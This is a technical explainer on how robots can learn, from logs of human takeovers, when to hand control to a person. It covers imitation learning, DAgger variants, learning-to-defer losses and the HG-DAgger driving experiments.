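# Learning when a robot should ask for help from records of past human interventions

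## What an intervention record contains and what can be learned from it

Robots that run on learned behaviour often work under human supervision. Someone watches an arm pack boxes, or sits in the driver's seat of a test car, and takes the controls when things go wrong. Many of these systems log who was in control at each moment. Researchers use the logs to improve the robot's own behaviour, and to work out when the robot should hand control to a person, so that nobody has to watch it all the time. The second use is limited because the log covers only the dangers that came up while somebody was watching, and a robot at work will meet others.

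The robot's *policy* is the program, usually a trained neural network, that maps what the robot observes to its next action. An *intervention* is a stretch of time in which a person takes control from the policy. An *intervention record* is a log of observations and actions that marks whether the person or the policy was in control at each step. *Deferral* means handing a decision or control to a person because the system determines that the person should have it.

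### Imitation, and why small errors grow

The simplest way to get a policy is behavioural cloning, in which a person does the task many times and a network learns to reproduce the person's actions. The training data are pairs (s, a) of a situation s and the action a that the person took in it. Training adjusts the network to maximise the average of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy π gives to action a in situation s.

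The person reached all of those situations. The robot will reach others as soon as it makes a mistake, and there it has nothing to copy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) bound the effect in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the policy departs from the expert with probability ε per step in situations the expert reaches, and the task lasts T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, the robot's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. Roughly, this is because the first slip can come at any of T steps, with probability about ε each time, and the robot may then go wrong for all the remaining steps, which can be nearly T. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, compared with 0.1 if each slip affected only the step where it happened.

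That result counts an action as right or wrong. Robot arms and cars have continuous actions, such as a displacement in millimetres or a steering angle, and their worst case is more severe. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error of a large class of cloning algorithms can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even with longer demonstrations. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) puts the growth at 2^H for a task of H steps. If a policy commits to k actions at a time and fits the demonstrator well over all k, the bound falls to (k+1)^(H/k). With k = 8, this reduces the base from 2 to about 1.3. These are worst-case bounds, and a given cloned robot may do far better. In all these results, the problem arises because, as *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential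 Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes, training on expert data guarantees a match with the expert only around the expert's own trajectories.

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed, goes after the missing situations directly:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy and record the situations it gets into. In early rounds the expert may choose some of the actions, so that a poor policy does not wander off somewhere irrelevant.
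3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2. At the end, keep the policy that does best in validation.

After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, which is linear in T for a fixed u. Here ε is the error on the situations that the learner visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct the mistake within a few steps, u is small, but if one wrong action breaks the cup, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for plain cloning.

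DAgger works better when the expert is a computer program than when it is a person. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people steer by feedback, but a person who supplies labels while the robot drives never sees their effect. If control switches rapidly back and forth between person and robot, the person feels something like a lag in the controls and starts to overcorrect. They therefore let the person take over completely and keep control until he or she chooses to give it back.

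### Who holds the gate

The rule that decides at each step whether the robot or a person should be in control is the *gate*. Write g(s) = 1 when the person has control and g(s) = 0 when the robot has it. The behaviour of the pair is then

team(s) = g(s) · human(s) + (1 − g(s)) · robot(s)

so the human's action goes through where the gate is 1 and the robot's where it is 0. Kelly and colleagues add one refinement to the notation that matters later: the person judges from the full situation, while the robot's policy receives only what its sensors deliver. A driver who brakes because a pedestrian looks distracted is using information that may appear nowhere in the log.

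Under *human-gated* control, a person watches the robot and decides when to take over. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) chose this arrangement for Sirius, the system in *Robot Learning on the Job*, because they wanted every task to end in success, but it requires the person's constant attention. Under *robot-gated* control, the robot decides when to ask, so one person can look after several machines. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) argues that human gating becomes impractical once a few people must supervise many robots, and that people are not always reliable judges of when a robot needs help. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed system in which two operators look after twelve robots. One walks the floor and calls for takeovers, and the other carries them out remotely. A trained model also predicts at every step whether a takeover is due,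 and a signal from either the model or a person is enough to stop the policy.

### Ten steps of a record

In the invented record below, a robot arm is carrying a cup to its place on a shelf. "Uncertainty" is a number that rises when several networks trained for the same task output different actions.

| Step | Cup (distance to its place) | Gate | Policy proposes | Robot executes | Uncertainty | What later methods extract |
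|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | level, 20 cm | 0 | forward 4 cm | forward 4 cm | 0.04 | |
| 2 | level, 16 cm | 0 | forward 4 cm | forward 4 cm | 0.05 | |
| 3 | level, 12 cm | 0 | forward 4 cm | forward 4 cm | 0.05 | |
| 4 | starting to tilt, 8 cm | 0 | forward 3 cm | forward 3 cm | 0.09 | pre-intervention segment |
| 5 | tilted, 5 cm | 0 | forward 1 cm | forward 1 cm | 0.14 | pre-intervention segment |
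| 6 | rim against shelf edge, 4 cm | 0 | forward 1 cm | forward 1 cm (blocked) | 0.19 | pre-intervention segment |
| 7 | rim still caught, 4 cm | 1 | forward 1 cm | back 3 cm | 0.22 | takeover moment; uncertainty at takeover; corrective action |
| 8 | tilted, 7 cm | 1 | forward 2 cm | level the cup | 0.17 | corrective action |
| 9 | level, 7 cm | 1 | forward 3 cm | up 2 cm | 0.08 | corrective action |
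| 10 | level, clear of the edge, 7 cm | 0 | forward 4 cm | forward 4 cm | 0.05 | |

The *takeover moment* is step 7, where the gate goes from 0 to 1. Anyone who wants to predict takeovers uses this step as the label, although people react late and the trouble began before it.

The *uncertainty at that moment* is 0.22. Kelly and colleagues logged the uncertainty at every takeover and used those values to set a threshold for their driving policy.

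Steps 4 to 6 are the *pre-intervention segment*, the robot-controlled steps just before a takeover. Liu and colleagues treat the last 15 robot actions before each takeover, about two seconds, as a separate class of data. They give these actions zero weight when they retrain the policy, reasoning that the person must have disliked what they saw. They chose two seconds based on watching their own operator. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) date failures more cautiously. Their annotator marks an interval from the earliest frame at which the failure may have begun to a frame by which it certainly had, aiming for 10 to 40 frames. At 20 control steps a second, that leaves between half a second and two seconds of uncertainty about when the failure began. One person did all the annotation, so it is unknown how closely two annotators would agree.

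The *corrective actions* are steps 7 to 9, and they differ in purpose and quality. *RaC* (2025) sorts intervention frames into recovery, which returns the robot to a workable position (steps 7 and 8 here), and correction, which makes progress on the task (step 9). *ROVE* (2026), which deals with humanoid robots that are hard to steer remotely, assumes from the outset that human takeovers mix good and bad control. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, skips the first few possible starting points in each takeover when it selects human actions to imitate.

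Logs differ in how much of such a table they keep. Kelly and colleagues added only the human-controlled steps to their training data and kept the uncertainty readings in a separate file. The 96-robot fleet stores only successful runs, but it stores them whole, with a flag on every frame for who supplied the action. In *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping the autonomous, human and resumed segments apart, and recording what triggered the takeover, the outcome, and both the action the policy proposed and the one the robot executed. Without the table's fourth column, nobody can check afterwards what the robot would have done at step 7. They also insist that if the cup above reaches its place, the run counts as assisted, even though the robot made the last move. It belongs under *intervention-aided success*, the share of tasks completed when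 the robot may ask for human help.

### Three different things to predict

A robot-gated system needs a prediction to act on, and there are three candidates:

- Takeover: would a person step in here? The gate column supplies the label.
- Failure: would the robot fail if it carried on alone? To label this, one needs runs in which the robot did carry on alone, and a takeover cuts the run short.
- Benefit: would the outcome be better with the person in control? This is the person's chance of success from the present situation minus the robot's, less whatever the switch costs. An ordinary log holds at most one of the two outcomes.

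Suppose the robot stops to adjust its grip on the cup. The manoeuvre is slow but works 95 times in 100. After seeing nothing move for three seconds, the operator loses patience and takes over with a joystick, which works 90 times in 100. A model that predicts takeovers should flag the pause, but a model that predicts failure should give it a low score. If the robot learns from this operator to ask for help during regrips, it will have learned his habit correctly but will succeed five fewer times in every 100.

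Measurements suggest that such cases are common. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. They trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to grade every action. By this measure, the robot's actions were about as good at the steps where people intervened as at the others. The difference was in the steps before a takeover, when progress had levelled off or reversed. Once in control, people often did little better than the robot. The human action had the higher estimated value in 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, depending on the participant, and 30.1 percent of takeover segments ended further from the goal than they began.

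These numbers are best read loosely, for two reasons. Participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, and if the study's protocol told them to do so, the finding about stalled progress partly reflects the instructions. The grading also favours the reference policy's way of doing the task, so a person who grasps an object from the left may lose marks for a good plan if the policy has learned to grasp from the right. Even so, a takeover in these data is weak evidence that the robot's last action was bad, and only moderate evidence that the person's next action was better.

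To study the benefit of handing over in another way, Li and colleagues collected simulated runs in which a fixed policy had failed, restored the exact state near the onset of each failure, and had an operator take over from there. The operator succeeded in 88.8 percent of attempts. Handing over was therefore usually worthwhile for failures that the robot had not resolved within the time allowed. However, for one task at a high difficulty level, they stopped collecting data after two attempts from the same starting point ran out of time. Because the protocol chose the moment of each takeover, the data don't show whether a person would have stepped in there unprompted. A simulator that can restore a state makes the benefit measurable because the robot and the person can each try from the same position, which is rarely possible with a physical robot.

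### Misses, false alarms and the cost of switching

A *miss* is a needed request that the robot did not make, and a *false alarm* is a request that was not needed. "Needed" means something different for each of the three predictions. For example, a request during the regrip above is correct if the goal is to match the operator, but a false alarm if the goal is to get more cups onto the shelf.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide because takeovers are rare. On held-out data from the eight participants, a random rule set to the human intervention rate had a precision of 8.4 percent, which puts that rate at roughly one step in twelve. A rule that never asked for help would be right more than nine times out of ten but miss every takeover. Teegavarapu and colleagues built their models to simulate supervisors, not to run on a robot. Their best model, based on stalled progress, caught 60.6 percent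 of the human interventions, and 17.5 percent of the steps it flagged were real interventions. A model based only on the quality of the robot's current action caught 44.9 percent, with a precision of 11.4 percent. If a robot used the better model to decide when to ask for help, it would miss about two in five interventions, and more than four in five of the steps flagged would be ones where people had not intervened.

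False alarms cost something even when the person handles them well. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, list the items: each intervention interrupts the supervisor's other work, each change of control brings a delay, and the intervention itself takes time. In the ThriftyDAgger paper Hoque and colleagues combine them in one formula for the burden on the supervisor:

burden = C · (L + I)

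C is the expected number of switches to human control in a run, L is the delay for switching there and back, and I is the expected number of actions the person takes per intervention. L and I are both counted in time steps. With a delay of 10 steps, four interventions of 20 steps each give 4 × (10 + 20) = 120, and two interventions of 40 steps each give 2 × (10 + 40) = 100. The person works for 80 steps in both cases. Frequent switching therefore adds delay, which is one reason to let the person keep control for a while once they have it.

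This formula does not count misses, which can harm the task or people near the robot. A designer who looks only at burden can therefore always lower it by having the robot ask less. Gao and colleagues similarly warn that a drop in a fleet's interventions is not an improvement if failures rise.

### Unfamiliar scenes and dangerous ones

Robot-gated systems commonly rely on a *novelty score*, a *risk score*, or both. The novelty score should rise when the current situation is unlike the training data. The risk score is a learned estimate of how likely the robot is to fail from the current state. One score can be high while the other is low.

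Suppose someone repaints the shelf green. Every image is now *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. The novelty score rises, but the robot puts the cup on the shelf as before, so a request for help would be a false alarm.

The edge of the shelf is the reverse case. The robot has approached it a thousand times, so the novelty score stays low, but a tilted cup will still catch on it. Hoque and colleagues call such places bottlenecks, and give the examples of moving a fork close to a person's mouth and putting an object on a shelf without disturbing the objects around it. Both tasks remain delicate however often the robot has done them. A record is useful here because it may contain dozens of earlier runs past the same edge, including some that went wrong.

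A *novel hazard* is a danger of a kind that prompted none of the recorded interventions. An example is a pan of hot oil under the shelf, in a workplace where no operator ever had to deal with one. If the camera picks up the pan, the novelty score may rise, but it may rise just as much for green paint, so the score can't distinguish the two. If the danger is a hairline crack in the cup, both scores may stay the same, because the image looks like thousands of harmless ones.

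The risk score is a poor backup in both situations. Hoque and colleagues say a learned risk estimate should be trusted only near the states it was trained on, and their gate requests help whenever the novelty score is high, whatever the risk score. For a danger outside the record, the request therefore depends on the novelty score, which measures how unfamiliar a scene looks, not how much harm it could do.

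## Theory from classification: learning to defer to an expert

The benefit of handing over has the best-developed theory of the things a gate might predict. The theory comes from classification, where a program assigns a label to each input, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" to a chest X-ray, and may pass some inputs to a person. *Learning to defer* means training the program to choose which inputs to pass on, using examples of the person's past answers. The results carry over to robots only in part, because a robot's surroundings, unlike an X-ray, can change while the person is thinking. But classification is simple enough to have an exact rule for handing over, and the rule shows what a log would have to contain.

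### From a fixed price to a fallible expert

The idea goes back to Chow, who in 1970 analysed a recognition system that may decline to answer, which is known as the *reject option*. Suppose a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1 and a refusal incurs a constant loss c. If the system's best guess is right with probability p, the expected loss from answering is 1 − p, so the system should refuse when p is below 1 − c. With c = 0.20, it should refuse when p is below 0.80. This rule does not depend on who handles the refused input or how well they handle it.

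Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) put the person into the formula. In place of the constant c, each deferral costs whatever error the expert makes on that input. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the problem the form that much of the later work builds on. A classifier h predicts a label. A *rejector* r, the counterpart of the gate, outputs 1 to defer and 0 to keep the decision. For an input x with correct label y and expert answer m, the system loss is

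loss(h, r) = average of [ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The loss counts the mistakes of whoever made the final decision.

To find the best rule, take one input x at a time and compare the two options:

- If the classifier keeps the decision, it should name the most probable label, and its expected error is 1 − max P(y | x).
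- If it defers, the expected error is 1 − P(m = y | x), where P(m = y | x) is the expert's chance of being right on inputs that look like x.

The system should therefore defer when the expert's chance of being right on this input exceeds the classifier's highest class probability. If the two are equal, either choice is optimal.

Suppose the classifier's best label has a 0.70 probability of being correct, and the expert is right 85 percent of the time on such inputs. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.30 for keeping the decision and 0.15 for deferring, so the system defers. Now add a penalty of 0.20 for each handover. The expected loss of deferring rises to 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35, which is more than 0.30, so the system keeps the decision. It defers only if the handover penalty is below 0.15.

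If the expert is right on only 60 percent of these inputs, deferring would raise the error from 0.30 to 0.40, even if the handover carried no penalty. Chow's rule with c = 0.20 would refuse the input in all of these cases, because the machine's confidence of 0.70 is below the threshold of 0.80. The expert's overall accuracy is also not enough to decide whether to defer, since someone who is right 95 percent of the time in general may do badly on exactly the inputs the machine often gets wrong.

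The expert may also have information that the machine lacks, such as a patient's history. P(m = y | x) averages over that information. If the history helps with half of the patients whose X-rays look alike, the rejector can't distinguish that half from the rest, so it must make the same decision for all of them.

### Adding a "defer" class

The system loss jumps between 0 and 1, so training by small adjustments gets no direction from it. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth *surrogate loss*. The network gets one extra output, so that a task with K labels has K + 1 outputs, and the last one means "defer". The outputs are positive and add up to 1. Write q_y for the output on the correct label and q_defer for the extra one. The loss on one example is

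−log q_y − 1{m = y} · log q_defer

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for classifiers. The second term is added only when the expert was right, and it pushes the "defer" output up. The trained system defers if that output is the largest.

At the minimum of this loss, each label's output equals its true probability divided by 1 + P(m = y | x), and the "defer" output equals P(m = y | x) divided by the same number. In the two-label example above, the outputs are 0.70/1.85 = 0.38 and 0.30/1.85 = 0.16 for the labels, and 0.85/1.85 = 0.46 for "defer". "Defer" has the highest output, as the optimal rule requires.

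A surrogate loss is *consistent* if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the true loss. This guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, and it holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

A simpler method, which is also consistent, is to train a classifier as usual, train a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and compare the two confidences. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier then learns nothing about the expert's strengths. They imagine a large group of inputs that the expert handles perfectly and a smaller group whose classes a straight line can separate. A linear classifier trained on all the inputs fits neither group well, but one trained together with a rejector can leave the large group to the expert and fit the small one.

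### The 2020 experiments

To test this argument, they generated 200 random problems of that kind with ten-dimensional inputs. The joint method beat the confidence comparison by an average of 6.39 percentage points of accuracy, with a 95 percent interval from 3.71 to 9.06. The gain depended on a weight, α, which multiplies the label term on examples that the expert gets right. It appeared when α was 0, which makes the classifier ignore those examples. The method only matched the confidence comparison when α was 1, the version that the consistency proof covers. So the benefit in this experiment came from making a weak model specialise, not from consistency alone.

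On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the expert was a program that classified the first k classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. Averaged over k, the joint method beat the confidence comparison by 1.01 points. With only 2,000 training images and k = 5, the gap grew to 7.79 points (70.12 against 62.33 percent). The loss that Mozannar and Sontag adapted from Madras and colleagues failed here because the classifier's training loss kept falling while the expert's stayed constant, so the system learned never to defer. On the 100-class version, the joint method beat the confidence comparison by 1.60 points for the middle range of expert ability.

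The experiment closest to human data used CIFAR10H, which has about fifty crowdworkers' labels for each of 10,000 images. The simulated expert drew an answer at random from those labels and was right 95.22 percent of the time. The joint system reached 96.29 percent accuracy and left 51.67 percent of the images to the classifier, while the confidence comparison reached 95.09 percent and left 79.48 percent. The test did not penalize deferral. The joint system was 1.20 percentage points more accurate than the confidence comparison but sent about 28 more of every 100 images to the expert, so at these settings a penalty of about 0.043 per deferral, where a mistake counts as 1, would have cancelled its advantage. The penalty for interrupting a robot's supervisor may well be higher.

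Two further tests used simulated experts on real data. On chest X-rays, the expert was always right if the image showed a support device and right 70 percent of the time otherwise. Methods were scored on how well they ranked sick patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The joint method's best score exceeded the comparison's by 0.016 to 0.043 across five conditions. On 24,783 tweets that annotators had sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither, the two methods did about equally well. The rate at which the classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets was 0.226 higher for African-American English than for other tweets. For an expert equally accurate on both groups, the gap was 0.03. The confidence comparison, which combined the classifier and the expert, was less fair than either, with a gap of 0.449.

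Nobody in these experiments had to handle a deferred case. The experiments show that the method can learn where an expert is strong when every example used to learn this is labeled with whether the expert was right.

### Repairs to the loss

Without a handover cost, the optimal rule depends only on whether the expert or the system is more likely to be right. With a cost, it depends on the actual probabilities. If the expert's is 0.85, the system's is 0.70 and the handover cost is 0.20, the system should not defer, because 0.85 − 0.20 is less than 0.70. The 2020 loss gives poor estimates of these probabilities. Its "defer" output, q_defer, should equal p/(1 + p), where p is the expert's chance of being right, so p = q_defer/(1 − q_defer). If an imperfectly trained network outputs 0.60, this gives p = 1.5, which isn't a valid probability.

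Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, identified this fault and proposed a loss that trains K + 1 separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each label and one for whether the expert is right. The last classifier's output is always between 0 and 1 and is *calibrated*, meaning that among inputs where it is 0.85, the expert is right about 85 percent of the time. The new loss is also consistent, and in their tests on hate speech, galaxy images and skin lesions, models trained with it were about as accurate as those trained with the old loss, and often more accurate.

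Consistency also says little about small models. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, built a case where a linear classifier and a linear rejector can together make no mistakes at all, and found that every earlier method they tried missed the solution. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to find a linear pair much better than coin-flipping, even when a perfect pair exists, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. For moderately sized problems, they find the best linear pair exactly with integer programming. For larger ones they propose a new loss:

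−2 · log( q_y + 1{m = y} · q_defer )

When the expert is right, either naming the correct label or deferring is fine, and this loss can reach zero by putting all the weight on one of them. The 2020 loss contains both −log q_y and −log q_defer, so on such an example it stays above zero even when there is no mistake to correct, and it is lowest when the weight is split equally between the two. The new loss is *realizable-consistent*, meaning that if some pair within the chosen family of models makes no errors, minimising the loss over that family finds an error-free pair. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) settled an open question by proving that the loss is also consistent in the older sense. The paper also gives losses with both properties for deferral costs other than the expert's error rate, so the cost can include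 the handover itself.

With several experts, another weakness of the extra-class design is that easy examples, on which most experts agree, dominate training. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show that if six of eight experts are right about an example, the 2020 loss gives it seven times the weight of ordinary training. They instead use one set of outputs for the labels and an independent yes-or-no output for each expert. On CIFAR-10 with 8, 16 and 32 largely redundant simulated experts, this system stayed at about 91.9 percent accuracy, roughly one point above the classifier alone. One competing method fell from 86.0 to 78.3 percent as the number of experts grew.

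The 2020 argument implies a drawback to this separation. The label scores now train without regard to the experts, so training no longer pushes a small classifier to specialise in what the experts find hard. That may not matter much for a robot with a large policy and a few interchangeable operators, but it could hurt a small onboard model more.

### Experts who tire, learn and have queues

All of these losses treat the expert as a fixed function. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) notes that learning to defer assumes a human decision maker who does not learn. But an operator who watches the same robot arm for a month learns how it tends to behave, and is slower at the end of a shift.

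*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies experts who come and go and whose accuracy drifts. The system learns as it works, and after each decision it gets feedback only on whether the option it chose was right. Under technical assumptions, its *regret*, the total loss above that of the best fixed rule in hindsight, grows at most like T^(2/3) over T decisions. The bound on average regret per decision therefore shrinks like T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many decisions. In a test on 100,000 news articles with three simulated experts whose specialities changed over time, the system mostly sent articles to experts who were good at them at the time.

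The system sometimes picks an option at random to learn about those it would not otherwise choose. Under the schedule in the proof, the chance of this is 10 percent at the thousandth round. Mislabelling a news article does little harm, but a robot arm holding a cup should not choose one action in ten at random. The proof also assumes that the sequence of inputs is fixed in advance, so decisions do not affect later inputs.

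The expert's availability is a further limit when one person looks after many machines. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model whose experts have a backlog. The optimal rule weighs the benefit of deferring the current query against the drawback of deferring at the current queue length, so the threshold for asking is higher when the experts are busier. When the queue is full, the system must use the model's own answer. Unlike a text query, a robot that meets a full queue needs a safe way to wait.

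### What a robot log lacks

In classification, each training example holds an input x, a correct label y and the expert's answer m. Mozannar and colleagues stress that y and m are different. In their X-ray example, y could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, and m could be the answer of a radiologist who had no part in that consensus.

Robot logs seldom hold a correct answer for each step. If the person's own action is used instead, as in imitation learning, the expert's action m equals the correct answer y by definition, so the expert is always right. The optimal rule is then to defer all the time if handovers are free. If each handover carries a penalty c, the rule is to defer when the robot's confidence is below 1 − c, which is Chow's rule of 1970. Learning to defer also accounts for the expert's own errors, but this has no effect when the expert is assumed to be always right.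 Teegavarapu and colleagues graded people's corrections and showed that this assumption is wrong in practice.

The idea of a correct label doesn't fit robot control well, since several slightly different movements may all be fine. The outcome of the task is a more natural measure. A log of whether each run succeeded and who was in control at each moment provides part of the information needed to apply the theory.

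The human's action is also missing for most steps. In the ten-step cup record above, it appears only at steps 7 to 9. Classification has methods for filling such gaps. In the CIFAR10H experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had expert answers for only 5,000 of the training images, so they trained a model to predict the expert's errors and used it to fill in the other 50,000. But they had chosen the 5,000 at random, while an operator takes over when something looks wrong. A model trained on takeovers therefore learns how well people perform in those situations and must extrapolate to normal operation.

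Another method gives more weight to the kinds of record that are rarely complete. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, use it for a system that chooses both an expert and a paid source of information for that expert, and that sees only some of the sources in training. If a source is present in one record in twenty, each such record counts twenty times. This leaves the training objective unbiased on average if three conditions hold:

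- The chance of observing each source is known.
- That chance is never zero.
- Given the input and the history, it does not depend on the outcome.

Takeovers can violate all of these conditions. Nobody knows the exact probability that an operator would have stepped in at step 5. Where operators never step in, no weight can make up for the missing data. Operators may also act on signs of trouble that the log does not contain. The method also needs a correct label in every record, so it would not remove the difficulty with y.

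### When a handover changes what comes next

Sending one patient's X-ray to a radiologist doesn't affect the next patient's X-ray, but a takeover at step 4 of the cup record changes every later step, because the cup never reaches the shelf edge at an angle. With a rule that treats each decision separately, the robot will tend to ask for help too late, since no single action before the collision looks harmful by itself.

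Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, deal with this directly. They take a fixed machine policy and a record of an expert's treatments and results, and learn a model of how patients' states change. At each step they compare deferring now with deferring one step later. The rule is to defer if

Pr[ V(machine now) < V(expert now) − c ] > τ

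Here V is the expected total reward up to the end, assuming the same rule decides who acts at every later step. The deferral cost is c, and τ is a safety threshold. The probability reflects uncertainty about the learned model and is estimated by drawing many plausible models from the data and counting how often the inequality holds.

Suppose a person who takes over at step 4 gets the cup onto the shelf 95% of the time, and a person who takes over at step 5 does so 88% of the time. With c = 0.05, deferring at step 4 is worth 0.90 and waiting is worth 0.88, so the robot should ask at step 4. A rule that counts only the immediate result would score the two choices equally, and the robot would not ask.

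Their artificial test has the same structure, with eight states and 15 steps. The reward is −5 in one state and 1 in every other. The machine policy makes poor choices in three earlier states, which raise the chance of reaching the bad one. When deferring carried no penalty, the sequential rule handed control to the expert in those earlier states. A version that considered only the next reward handed over control once it was in the bad state. In the cup example, that would mean asking for help after the rim had caught.

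The table gives the average total reward, with the share of steps deferred in brackets. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Who decides | Artificial test | Diabetes simulator | HIV data, case 1 | HIV data, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine policy alone | −1.80 | 13.20 | 5.84 | 3.29 |
| Expert policy alone | 5.49 | 34.24 | 14.12 | 5.63 |
| One-step rule of Mozannar and Sontag | 6.37 (47%) | −15.16 (1%) | 3.82 (29%) | 4.73 (42%) |
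| One-step rule of Madras and colleagues | 5.73 (100%) | 35.39 (33%) | 3.33 (40%) | 4.97 (36%) |
| Sequential rule of Joshi and colleagues | 8.03 (51%) | 36.93 (40%) | 14.79 (34%) | 8.75 (46%) |

The sequential rule has the best score in every column, but the margins vary widely. In the diabetes simulator, where a dose shows its effect soon, the rule of Madras and colleagues comes close with fewer handovers. In the first HIV case, the sequential rule's lead over the expert alone is within the margin of error. Mozannar and Sontag's method learned its own treatments, while the sequential rule used the fixed machine policy, so their scores are not quite comparable. This difference helps explain how their method could score below the machine alone. The diabetes "clinician" was a learned policy, and the HIV results come from past records of 32,960 patients, so no doctor answered a request from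 the system.

For robots, this work closes the gap about later states. It also replaces the correct label with a reward, which a robot log can supply if someone records how each run ended. The gap about missing human actions remains, because Joshi and colleagues had records in which the expert's policy was in control throughout, while an intervention record shows people only from the moment they chose to step in. If people took over only at step 7, the method would have to extrapolate from those takeovers to estimate what one at step 4 would achieve. The restored simulator states that Li and colleagues used could provide some of the missing starting points, but only for failures the simulator can reproduce.

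## A threshold learned from takeovers: the HG-DAgger driving experiments

Learning to defer requires an estimate of how well the person would do if asked, which a robot log seldom provides. Kelly and colleagues did without this estimate in HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger). They used the uncertainty readings from takeovers to set a threshold, and treated any situation with higher uncertainty as dangerous for the policy.

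### From takeovers to a threshold

The *permitted set* is the set of situations in which the driver is content to let the policy drive. Nobody writes it down in advance, and it shows only in the moments when the driver steps in. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. A person drives, and behavioural cloning on the recording gives a first policy.
2. The policy drives while the person watches. When the person judges that the car has left the permitted set, he or she takes over, and the system logs the policy's uncertainty at that moment.
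3. The person brings the car back to a safe position and then returns control. The system stores the person's actions from this stretch, and nothing from the stretches that the policy drove.
4. After a round of drives, the new actions join all the earlier ones, the policy trains again on the larger set, and the next round starts at step 2.

Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger doesn't suit tasks in which a person can't spot danger and react to it quickly. It is still used within that limit. *Learning from Fleet Experience* applies the same loop to several robots at once and uses all the takeovers to train one shared policy.

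The policy is an ensemble of networks, each of which proposes a steering angle and a speed. The uncertainty reading, called *doubt*, measures how far the proposals scatter. If v₁ is the variance of the proposed steering angles and v₂ the variance of the proposed speeds, then

doubt = √(v₁² + v₂²)

which is the norm, or length, of the list (v₁, v₂). With v₁ = 0.12 and v₂ = 0.09, doubt is √(0.0144 + 0.0081) = 0.15. Steering and speed have different units, so the score also depends on how the two are scaled.

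Kelly and colleagues expect the policy to drive badly where doubt is high, both because the networks had little data there and because those places are likely to be more dangerous. Drivers tend to avoid dangerous places, so less data comes from them.

The threshold is the mean doubt over the last quarter of the logged takeovers. Early takeovers interrupted poorly trained policies that had little in common with the final one, so the late readings are more relevant. Using only the very last ones would leave too few to average, and a quarter is the compromise. Suppose a training run produced 16 takeovers, with these doubts in order:

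0.41, 0.37, 0.35, 0.38, 0.30, 0.33, 0.26, 0.29, 0.24, 0.21, 0.23, 0.18, 0.13, 0.22, 0.11, 0.14

The last four add up to 0.60, so the threshold is 0.15. The mean of all sixteen would be 0.26, which is higher than any of the last four.

### Testing the threshold

The task was to drive along a two-lane, one-way road past stationary cars without hitting one or leaving the road. These cars were about 30 metres apart, each in a randomly chosen lane. The policy received seven numbers: the driven car's sideways position, heading and speed, its distance to each edge of its lane, and the distance to the next car in each lane.

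Training began with 10,000 labels, each a human action recorded in a particular situation. Five rounds of takeovers then added at most 2,000 labels each. The last round added fewer because the policy had learned to avoid unsafe situations without help.

To test the threshold in simulation, Kelly and colleagues started the policy in situations with doubt above or below the threshold and let it drive alone, which measures failure directly. The situations with doubt at or below the threshold form the *estimated permitted set*.

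| Start | Collisions per 1,000 m | Road departures per 1,000 m | Mean length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the estimated permitted set | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1.63 s |
| Outside it | 7.533 | 12.092 | 3.74 s |

Collisions were 12 times as frequent from starts outside the set, and road departures 20 times as frequent. Doubt at a single moment therefore helped predict what happened next, but it is hard to say how much because Kelly and colleagues give neither the number of starts nor an error range for these rates. The two identical rates in the first row suggest that the rates rest on few events.

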